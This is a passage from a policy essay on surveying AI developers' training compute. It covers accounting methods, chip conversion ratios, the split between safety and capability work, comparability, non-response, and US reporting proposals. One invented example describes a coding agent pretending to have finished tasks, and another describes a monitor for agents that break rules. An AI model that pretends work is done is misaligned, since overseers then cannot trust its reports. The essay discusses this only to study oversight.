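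Anthropic defined the categories itself. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and so describes the 6% as conservative. Another laboratory could count the same work as safety and report a higher figure. According to BusinessToday, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories lack standard methods. The 6% is useful as a baseline for Anthropic's later figures, but not for ranking companies.

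### From job logs to a disclosure

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) provides the most detailed accounting method so far. It proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable, which requires measuring that share. A survey can use the same method to measure the share without limiting it.

The company first logs every job in a database, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and datasets. For inference jobs, it includes the model, the number of tokens and, unless the company has promised not to keep it, the transcript. The log links each job to the agent that started it, which solves the problem of the agent with 200 experiments. It also records whether an inference job's output is later used in training.

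Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and people then decide whether each job serves capability research. Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines waiting to replace failed ones, broken machines, and new equipment that it hasn't started using.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

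| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, with outputs later used for training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They count the first two rows together as capability work, which makes 66%. If the company left idle chips out of the total, the same work would come to 71%, so a survey has to tell every company whether to include them. It also needs a rule for chips that a stalled job has reserved. If a job holds 10,000 chips for ten days and a software fault stops it for two of those days, one company might count the 480,000 lost chip-hours as research and another might count them as idle. The easiest rule to apply is to count reserved hours as part of the job.

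Chip-hours are more practical to report than the FLOP that Chan and colleagues would use, because nobody has to estimate utilisation. But an hour of an inefficient experiment then counts as much as an hour of a well-run training job, so the two kinds of survey can give quite different shares for the same research. The categories also differ, since Dean and Larsen treat the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as internal inference, whereas Chan and colleagues' categories would more naturally put them under post-training. In the earlier invented project, those attempts took 1.4 × 10^25 of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for reinforcement learning. A company that switched from one scheme to the other would appear to have automated a good deal of its research.

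In the last accounting step, the company publishes its allocation, for example every two weeks. Dean and Larsen propose that it also publish its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as something other than capability work. It would choose these projects at random in proportion to compute, so large projects would be the most likely to appear and large mistakes could be found with little effort. With 30 independent draws, a project that uses a tenth of the compute classified this way has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and one that uses a hundredth has a 26% chance.

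For a confidential survey, the company would send all of this to the collecting body instead, and the project descriptions in particular should stay there. Quarterly reports would be frequent enough. Fortnightly reports would require 26 forms a year, and the figures would swing whenever a large run started or stopped.

### Converting between chips

Dean and Larsen ask companies to disclose their conversion ratios because the choice of ratio can change the answer. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on peak speed, so a chip that can perform twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. This measure suits work that keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but is less suited to text generation, where memory is often the bottleneck.

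Suppose that throughout a quarter, a developer uses 100,000 H100s for R&D and 50,000 newer chips to serve customers. The newer chip has three times the peak speed of an H100 but reads from memory only 1.5 times as fast.

| Conversion based on | H100-equivalents for R&D | H100-equivalents for serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 100,000 | 150,000 | 40% |
| Memory speed | 100,000 | 75,000 | 57% |

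Both ratios are defensible. Peak speed is easier to look up and is the usual basis, while memory speed is probably closer to what the newer chips contribute when they generate text. The company could report that most of its compute went to research if it used memory speed, but not if it used peak speed, so a limit on research compute would give it a reason to choose peak speed.

The ratio affects the split only when the developer uses different mixes of chips for different purposes. If the developer divided both types equally between R&D and serving, the R&D share would be 50% under any ratio. In practice, companies may well use their newest chips for one kind of work first, so the R&D share could change just because new chips arrived.

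Even peak speed depends on number precision, and the Frontier Model Forum's rule of counting every operation equally doesn't specify which precision's peak to use for the ratio. Chips with the same peak speed can also perform differently in practice. Denain and Wu point out that the H800, a chip many Chinese developers use, has the same peak as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so they assume lower utilisation for it.

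A fixed table of ratios will also become outdated. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that chip designs are now developing in several directions with different bottlenecks, so one trend line can no longer describe them all. Some new designs keep their data in memory on the chip, so the speed of the usual external memory is a very poor predictor of their performance.

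Respondents could report raw hours for each type of chip and each purpose. They shouldn't convert the hours to a common unit themselves, because the collecting body could apply one table of ratios to every company and recalculate old quarters whenever it changed the table. A developer with four types of chip and four purposes would fill in 16 boxes, and its scheduling software could supply most of the figures. But the figures would also show which suppliers the developer depends on, so secrecy matters more for this form than for one with a single total.

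### Work that serves both safety and capability

The hardest distinction to make in any of these schemes is between capability and safety research. Dean and Larsen count work as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases. Two invented projects show the effect that the choice of rule can have.

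In the first, a company trains its coding agent to admit when it hasn't finished a task instead of pretending it has. The training makes the agent more honest, which is a safety goal, and more useful to paying customers. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, this training counts as capability work. Under Anthropic's, the company has to judge whether the benefits are equal. If it decides the safety benefit is greater, it would presumably count the whole project as safety.

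In the second project, researchers build a monitor that detects when agents break rules. The company classifies it as safety work and files its return. Two quarters later, another team uses the monitor's scores as a reward signal to train a better agent. The earlier classification was reasonable at the time, but the work has now improved capability. Dean and Larsen's log would show the later use, because it records what feeds into training. It is better for the survey to count only the new training as capability work than to revise the old figure, since otherwise a company could never treat any quarter's figures as final.

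Suppose the first project takes 4% of the company's R&D compute, the second takes 3%, and another 6% goes to work that is indisputably safety. If any capability benefit, even a later one, makes a project count as capability work, the safety share is 6%. If projects are classified by their main purpose, and the company regards both as mainly about safety, the share is 13%. Counting half of each mixed project as safety gives 9.5%. The company can therefore more than double its reported safety share without changing how it uses its compute.

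Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather classify too much as capability work than too little, because they are designing a limit on such work and companies would have a strong incentive to label it as something else. They also want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, even if it doesn't track exactly which activities improve models.

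A survey without a limit has less need to over-count capability work deliberately. Companies would still like to look responsible, but they gain little from a flattering label if individual answers stay secret. Over-counting would also distort the figures for anyone who wants to know how much safety research the industry does. A third category for mixed work is better. The company in the example would report 6% safety, 7% mixed and 87% capability, and the collecting body could apply whichever rule suits the question.

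Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, and a survey could do the same. If each company had to classify only the projects that used more than 0.5% of its R&D compute individually, it would have at most 200 to judge each quarter, and usually far fewer. Teams could label the rest by department.

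## What makes two developers' figures comparable

Two developers can fill in the same form and still give answers that mean different things. Their answers are comparable only if they are accurate and use the same definition, measurement method and period. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't ensure that the others are met.

Suppose companies A and B do identical work. In one quarter, each uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for it. Company A correctly reports all of this compute, based on its chip usage. Each row of the table changes one thing about B's answer, with figures in units of 10^25 FLOP.

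| What B does differently | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: leaves out synthetic data | 10 | 8 |
| Method: counts from the model's design, with a formula that misses a tenth of the work | 10 | 9 |
| Period: its quarter ends a month later, while compute use grows fivefold a year | 10 | 11.4 |
| Accuracy: assumes 40% utilisation when its chips ran at 32% | 10 | 12.5 |

If A had used B's formula in the second row, both would have reported 9. Both answers would be wrong but still comparable. Errors can also cancel out. If B left out its synthetic data and overstated its utilisation, it would report 8 × 1.25 = 10, the same as A, and nobody would suspect a problem.

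Keeping the answers secret changes none of these numbers, and it leaves the collecting body as the only outsider that can notice a mistake.

### The argument for asking in confidence

The usual argument is that confidential reporting leads to comparable figures because developers will give more detail if only the collecting body sees it, and with enough detail the body can recalculate every answer on one basis.

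Decent evidence supports the first premise. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company hesitated before publishing some measurements of its models because they show competitors where it stands. OpenAI shares much more in private. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements in November 2026 giving four outside assessors access to resources such as model checkpoints, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

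Anthropic gave METR similarly deep access for its study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. The public version leaves out some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

These assessors work under terms agreed with one company at a time, and OpenAI gives each of them what its evaluation needs. This is quite different from entering the same details on a standard form every quarter. The first premise is plausible for developers that agree to take part, but these cases don't show how many would.

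Detailed reporting lets the collecting body correct for some differences between two developers' figures. If both list synthetic data separately, the body can include it for both or leave it out for both. If both report monthly, it can combine the months to cover the same quarter. To correct for different methods, it needs the inputs to each calculation, such as parameters, tokens, chip-hours and utilisation. It can't correct a wrong utilisation reading this way, because it would repeat the calculation with the same wrong number. A developer willing to provide this detail may still be unable to separate synthetic data from reinforcement-learning attempts if its logs mix the two.

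Even when both premises hold, only the collecting body can compare one developer with another. Everyone else sees only totals, which they can compare between quarters or countries. For those totals to be meaningful, developers must still count the same things. If only one of developers A and B counts synthetic data, adding A's 10 to B's 8 gives 18, which is neither the total with synthetic data (20) nor the total without it (16).

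### The loss figures of late 2026

Two leading developers recently published figures for pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, within weeks of each other, which gives a rare chance to test these ideas. To calculate this loss, a developer has the model predict a test text token by token, then averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

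OpenAI measured its models on internal code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that made breakthroughs in mathematics about 0.76. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply. As Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan cautioned that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

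Losses per token are in different units because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's tokens average four bytes of text and company B's average five, and their models' losses per token are 0.80 and 0.95. B's model has the higher loss per token but the lower loss per byte, at 0.19 against 0.20 for A's. The collecting body could make this conversion if it knew the average token lengths, but it couldn't work out how Claude would have scored on OpenAI's code without running the model on it.

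A confidential survey that only collected two developers' loss curves could not compare them any better than the public can. To get comparable losses, it would have to give every developer the same test text before anyone measured loss. Compute figures are easier to make comparable because each total is a sum, so the body running the survey can add or remove items later.

Even the shapes of developers' loss curves are hard to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR post, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet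 och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. A ratio of slopes depends heavily on the earlier slope. If OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.05 a year before the break, the same pace in 2026 would have been a threefold acceleration.

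Cotra and Denain regard the published series as incomplete evidence and discuss what additional data would help to interpret it. The explanations that people have proposed since then would each need different data to test:

- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The training compute of each model would help to test this.
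- The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, as thezvi reports. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the series corrects for this. Scoring every model again on a second text, per byte, would help to rule out an artefact.
- METR's researchers note that two indices of capability show no break at the same time. Techkoll describes their tentative explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs. Test scores at fixed output lengths would bear on that.

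OpenAI attributes the break mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. A confidential survey could check some of this by collecting compute figures for each model without publishing them.

Microsoft provided the one direct comparison when, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that the numbers were directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way. He called Microsoft's access to the test text a special case and said other laboratories would need shared test data and a per-byte measure.

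A shared test can still favour one developer. A model trained on a lot of code similar to OpenAI's would do well on this text without being better at anything else. Patel and Han ran into this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), when they trained small models on datasets from different years. They gave up on comparing losses and used ten simple benchmarks instead, which made their results noisier.

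Comparable figures can also measure too little. The losses in this table all come from OpenAI's series, and the scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by IT之家.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores, because loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. A compute survey that counted only pre-training would also miss reinforcement learning, even if every developer followed its rules.

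### A common questionnaire with uncommon answers

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary questionnaire for AI companies since February 2025. It asks how they manage risks, not how much compute they use, and the OECD publishes the answers. One stated aim is to make companies' practices easier to compare.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. All the reports answered a standard questionnaire, with 39 questions in seven sections on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, but the organisations chose the scope, length and level of detail of their answers. Thirteen reports described the whole company, ten mixed company policies with information on specific models, and one concentrated more on models. Eight organisations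 wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as companies that deploy AI, and the rest took mixed or other approaches. The reports ran from nine pages to 60.

A compute question worded as loosely as these would have the same problem. If a survey asked companies how much compute they use to train advanced models, one might report the figure for its latest model, another the total for everything it trained that year, and a third its share of a joint project. These figures would not be comparable, even though all three companies had answered the same question.

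The wording was loose so that start-ups, telecoms operators and cloud companies could all take part. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* presents Version 2.0 as a way to bring in an even wider range of organisations, which could make comparison harder still. A survey of frontier training runs needs far less flexibility because its respondents do much the same work.

Some companies may also like vague questions because vague answers are hard to rank. Bogen and colleagues report that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants in the OECD exercise and met objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. An advantage of a confidential survey is that its organizers can promise not to publish rankings and still insist on precise answers.

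### Tools for putting answers on one basis

Itemised answers help most when each line includes the inputs as well as the result. If a developer lists a sparse model's active parameters, total parameters and tokens, the collecting body can see whether the developer used the wrong parameter count to calculate compute. That error would go unnoticed if the form asked only for total compute. Parameter and token counts are commercially sensitive, but the developer could run the same check in a spreadsheet on its own machines and submit only the totals.

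A *shared practice case* tests whether companies read the rules in the same way. Before the first survey, the collecting body sends every developer the same file of records for an invented project, and each developer calculates the total. Chemistry laboratories run a similar test by all analysing one sample. Suppose the right answer is 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP and five developers report 8.0, 8.1, 8.0, 9.5 and 12.0 × 10^25. Because the records are identical, the differences must come from the rules or the arithmetic. If generating the project's synthetic data took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and training its teacher model took 4 × 10^25, the developer reporting 9.5 probably included the synthetic data by mistake, and the one reporting 12.0 probably included the teacher model. The body can then rewrite the instructions and send out a second case.

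The practice case is probably the most useful of these tools for the effort involved, because it takes perhaps a day of staff time and reveals nothing about anyone's real models. It can't show whether a company's own logs are reliable. To test at least a little how the company handles imperfect logs, the invented records should include some of the faults found in real ones, such as a week of missing utilisation data or a mislabelled job.

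*Stated error ranges* show which differences are too small to mean anything. If developer A reports 10 and developer B reports 12, each give or take 20%, B may well have used less compute than A. Independent errors partly cancel when answers are added, because the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of answers. If ten companies each report 10, give or take 2, their total is 100, give or take about 6 (2 × √10 ≈ 6.3).

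A shared error doesn't shrink like this as more companies are added. If all ten companies use a formula that misses a tenth of the work, their total is 10% too low. Their growth rate is still right if the formula misses the same share every year. The form also has to define the range, for instance as one the company expects to contain the true value nine times out of ten. Otherwise, the companies' ranges won't be comparable.

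*Restated figures* keep a series consistent when the rules change. Suppose a company reports 10 in one quarter, then starts counting synthetic data and reports 15 in the next. Its compute seems to have grown by 50%. If it recalculates the first quarter under the new rule and gets 13, the real growth was about 15%. OpenAI was able to report GPT-3.5's loss on its current test data because it can run an old model on new text. Developers can't rerun an old training job to measure its compute, so they have to keep the logs. A voluntary survey could ask them to keep the inputs to each answer for, say, three years.

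*Reconciliation* compares the answer with records that the company keeps for other reasons. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 40% utilisation takes:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, a declared run of 70 million chip-hours costs about $140 million. If the company paid a cloud provider $420 million for the quarter, it rented about 210 million chip-hours, and the declared run accounts for a third of them. The rest may have gone to experiments and serving customers, but the company should be able to say so. Bills are only a rough check because the hourly price varies. The same $420 million buys 140 million chip-hours at $3 an hour and 280 million at $1.50. Chip-hours from the scheduling software are better if the company will provide them, and the bill can then help check whether they are complete.

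### Checking declared totals and looking for missing runs

These tools mostly catch honest mistakes, because a company that wants to mislead the survey could alter its totals and inputs together. In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish the problem of verifying the compute that such a company declares for a run from the problem of verifying that it has no undeclared runs.

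Possible checks on a company's report include comparing the two ways of measuring compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The comparison is the natural check on a declared total. The two counts usually differ somewhat, so only a large gap, such as a threefold one, needs an explanation. However, the company supplies both numbers, and agreement between them doesn't reveal a run that it left off the form. Finding such a run requires a source other than the form, such as an employee or the cloud company, which might be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information.

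Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the same division for treaties between states and go further into the machinery. Verifiers would first establish that declared models came from the computation a company claims. They would then account for the use of every known data centre and look for hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this:

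- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that record signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A verifier could use sensors to estimate a data centre's total computation from its power use, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. The verifier would also rerun parts of the declared work on trusted chips to check that it was real. Many of these devices don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain possible to evade until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready, but their success depends on how many people know about a hidden run and how loyal they are.

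The methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5,000 H100s about two months at 40% utilisation, so even the smaller runs in a frontier survey fall within that range. But power sensors and interviews would be excessive for a voluntary survey meant to produce reliable statistics, because a developer with something to hide would be more likely to decline to take part than to forge a consistent set of logs.

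A lighter check could borrow from the arrangement between OpenAI and Apollo Research. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. A compute survey could ask a senior engineer to sign each return on similar terms, and have an outside assessor trace one randomly chosen run from the form to the job logs. The assessments OpenAI has agreed to so far focus on alignment and safeguards, so this task would have to be added, but an assessor who already has access to the company's technical records could probably do it in a few days.

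## Voluntary and compulsory reporting

Common definitions and outside checks help only with companies that respond. A survey of ordinary businesses can usually produce a decent total even if a fifth of them don't respond, but a survey of frontier training can miss half of its total if one large AI developer declines.

### One refusal among five

Statisticians call missing answers *non-response*. The error that it causes in an average depends on how many answers are missing and how unusual they are:

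error = share missing × (average of those who answered − average of those who didn't)

If 200 of 1,000 bakeries ignore a sales survey, and their sales average 10% less than those of the bakeries that reply, a statistics office using only the replies will overestimate average sales by about 2%. The error is small because no bakery is far larger than the others and the ones that didn't reply are similar to the ones that did.

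Suppose five developers do all of a country's frontier training. In one year, companies A, B, C, D and E use 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 100 × 10^25. The last column shows the result if the office assumes that a missing company is the same size as the average respondent.

| Who refuses | Response rate | Sum of answers | Total with the missing company estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
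| Nobody | 100% | 100 | – |
| E | 80% | 97 | 121 |
| C | 80% | 85 | 106 |
| A | 80% | 50 | 63 |

The response rate is 80% whichever company refuses, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about the quality of the total. Filling the gap with an average makes the total worse when E is missing and improves it only slightly when A is missing. An outside estimate of the missing company's compute is a better substitute. If outsiders estimate A's compute at 30 to 80, the office can publish a total of 80 to 130 and explain why the range is so wide.

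Missing answers distort growth rates even more. Suppose that A triples its compute the next year, to 150, while the other four companies double theirs, to a combined 100. The true total rises from 100 to 250. If A answered in the first year but refuses in the second, the reported total is 100 in both years, and the industry seems to have stopped growing. The office could compare only the four companies that answered in both years. This would show a doubling, which is much closer to the true growth but still too low, because A was growing fastest.

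The companies that refuse to answer a voluntary survey are probably not a random sample. A company that is about to pull ahead has a lot to hide, and one that has fallen behind may not want its investors to find out. A company that can choose when to share its figures will also tend to share them when they help its case. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure about the size of its training runs, for example, supported the lower legal threshold it was arguing for.

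A missing response could mean that a developer trained nothing above the threshold or that it refused to answer, so the form needs a box for "no runs this quarter".

### What happens when answering becomes optional

In 2003 the US Census Bureau tested a voluntary version of the American Community Survey, which households are normally required by law to answer. The share of households that replied by mail fell by more than 20 percentage points. The bureau could make up for much of this drop with phone calls and visits, but it estimated that keeping the results as precise as before would cost at least $59 million more a year.

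A larger, unplanned test came in 2011, when Canada's government made the long census questionnaire voluntary. About 94% of households had answered the compulsory version in 2006, and 69% answered the voluntary one. Response rose to about 98% when the questionnaire became compulsory again in 2016. Statistics Canada had sent the voluntary form to a third of households instead of a fifth to make up for expected refusals, but still withheld results for more than 1,000 small communities because too few people there replied.

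Households are a poor guide to how AI companies will behave. A company has lawyers who read the word "voluntary" carefully, but it also has a reputation with the officials who are asking. More importantly, Canada's remedy of sending out more forms to make up for missing ones isn't available here, because a survey of frontier developers already asks every company it can find.

AI companies have a mixed record of answering voluntary questionnaires. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index submitted reports, and the OECD's questionnaire drew 24 responses. Both schemes publish the answers, so a confidential survey might do better. The US Commerce Department's survey of January 2024 should be the best evidence on compulsory reporting, but its response rate is not public. The Federal Register mentions companies that completed the survey, but not how many there were.

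### The American rule that never took effect

The United States came close to having a permanent compulsory survey. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models under the Defense Production Act. This law lets the president require reports from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security conducted a survey in January 2024 and proposed in September 2024 to make the reporting quarterly.

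The proposed rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law and people in the United States. It listed the foreign branches of American organisations but not their foreign subsidiaries, so it might not have covered a British laboratory set up as a separate company.

A training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered a report, as did acquiring or developing a cluster of chips with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast links between its machines. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that peak at 16-bit precision, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40% utilisation. The rule covered plans for the next six months as well as current work, so a run planned for September would have appeared in both the April and July notifications.

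| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the bureau of runs and clusters | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answer the bureau's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete filing | 14 days after notice |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

The last step is worth copying in any survey. A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing for nearly two years, even if only to confirm that it had no covered activity. The bureau could then have distinguished a drop in covered activity from a failure to file.

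The rule was a surprisingly poor source of compute statistics, though, because a run's total compute was not among the required topics. The questions had to cover training activities and their security, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The bureau could ask for more, but compute mainly determined who had to report. The rule specified that a multiplication and addition done together count as two operations, and that training includes reinforcement learning. It did not specify whether to count synthetic data, or whether a base run and a later continuation are one run or two.

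The bureau expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. For 15 companies, the most it thought would qualify, that is about 330 hours each, or 83 a quarter. A form limited to compute should take much less time, since most of the proposed questions concerned security and testing. The bureau promised to keep the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

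In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. By contrast, two other organisations used their public comments to ask the bureau to collect more information.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) is a comment written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology. Chaudhry asked for notice of unexpected model behaviour within a week, raw test data, and a confidential channel for employees. Chaudhry also proposed a registry of large collections of chips, with chipmakers reporting big sales and data centres reporting what they hold. The registry would help a compute survey a good deal, because the survey office would know which companies have enough chips for a large run and should be contacted.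 The office could also roughly estimate the compute of any company that doesn't reply.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended letting individual staff and third parties report voluntarily, alongside compulsory reporting by companies. It also suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) become a clearing house that passes safety-critical information to other bodies. Sharing information this way makes sense for warnings about a dangerous model, but it would be a mistake for a statistical survey, because developers would answer more cautiously if they didn't know who might read the form.

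President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and there is no sign that the bureau ever issued a final rule. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so another administration could try again to require reporting without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the act's reporting powers in force.

### Where the American debate stands

As of December 2026, the United States has no compulsory federal survey of training compute, and the leading proposals would not create one. Those proposals still show what companies and legislators are prepared to accept.

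The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants developers to publish technical data voluntarily. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP lists the data it wants, including how each company divides its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, non-training research and commercial use. It opposes a legal duty to publish this information and would reserve such duties for risk management, safety incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

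IFP gives two reasons why companies could publish more. Every leading developer probably already knows the general facts about how training scales, so publishing them would reveal little. Figures about a particular company are more sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest in them outweighs the commercial cost. It notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

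The argument that rivals already know is convincing for general science but not for one company's quarterly compute, which rivals mostly have to guess. The public-interest argument is good, but the company would bear any harm from disclosure while everyone else benefited. The examples from 2020 and 2022 both predate ChatGPT, when much less money depended on secrecy, and developers have since become less open. IFP hopes that employees and industry bodies will restore the old norm, which may be optimistic. However, IFP objects to compulsory *publication* and accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government, so a compulsory confidential form would not plainly conflict with its position.

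The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make reporting compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, the bill covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years, would have extra duties, including sending the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) gives the maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules as $1 million per violation per day.

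The bill would create much of what a compute survey needs, although these reports would not contain compute figures. The department would publish a register of large developers, which could serve as a list of respondents. It would also send Congress an annual report with anonymised totals, though only for safety incidents. Adding a line for training compute to the quarterly return would be a small change.

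The bill has some awkward features for a statistician. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, so a company would have to trust many offices with them instead of one. The department could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. A developer that spent billions on research but kept every run below 10^26 would therefore not have to report, however good its models were.

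In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for covering only a handful of companies and leaving start-ups alone. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, argues that the bill does little to set up the new Commerce office that would review all the confidential reports, license outside assessors and collect fees. Developers have good reason to worry about sending secrets to an understaffed office. IFP proposes giving $84 million a year and 184 staff to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce body that tests AI models, which would be a more natural choice to run a technical survey.

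The bill has not passed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the text was still unpublished. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the same areas, but the update would let stricter state laws stand. Since the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill, and its reporting duties could change before then.

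The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June bill, would also require reports to the Commerce Department. According to IFP, it would cover models used only inside a company, including any that shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research. Events would trigger these reports, so they would be too irregular to provide a quarterly series.

The current arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outsider check their controls, and put an independent board committee in charge. The commitments do not include reporting training compute.

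On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies only "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the same timetable on 6 December. It is too early to know whether the companies will meet it.

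The accord shows that leading developers will sign voluntary commitments with deadlines, and by January all six signatories should have auditors in place who could also check a compute return. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Six auditors using six methods would produce compute figures that nobody could combine into a total. Membership is also incomplete, since Microsoft has not signed.

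Secrecy about the rules can also discourage companies. The White House held a meeting on frontier-model rules in August 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies. Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the government kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. A survey can keep every answer secret and still publish its form, definitions and threshold, so that a small developer can work out whether it is in scope before anyone contacts it.

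### Why a developer might say yes

A company deciding whether to answer weighs staff time and the risk of a leak against what it gets back. If the results are public, it gets them whether or not it answers, so each company would rather let the others answer.

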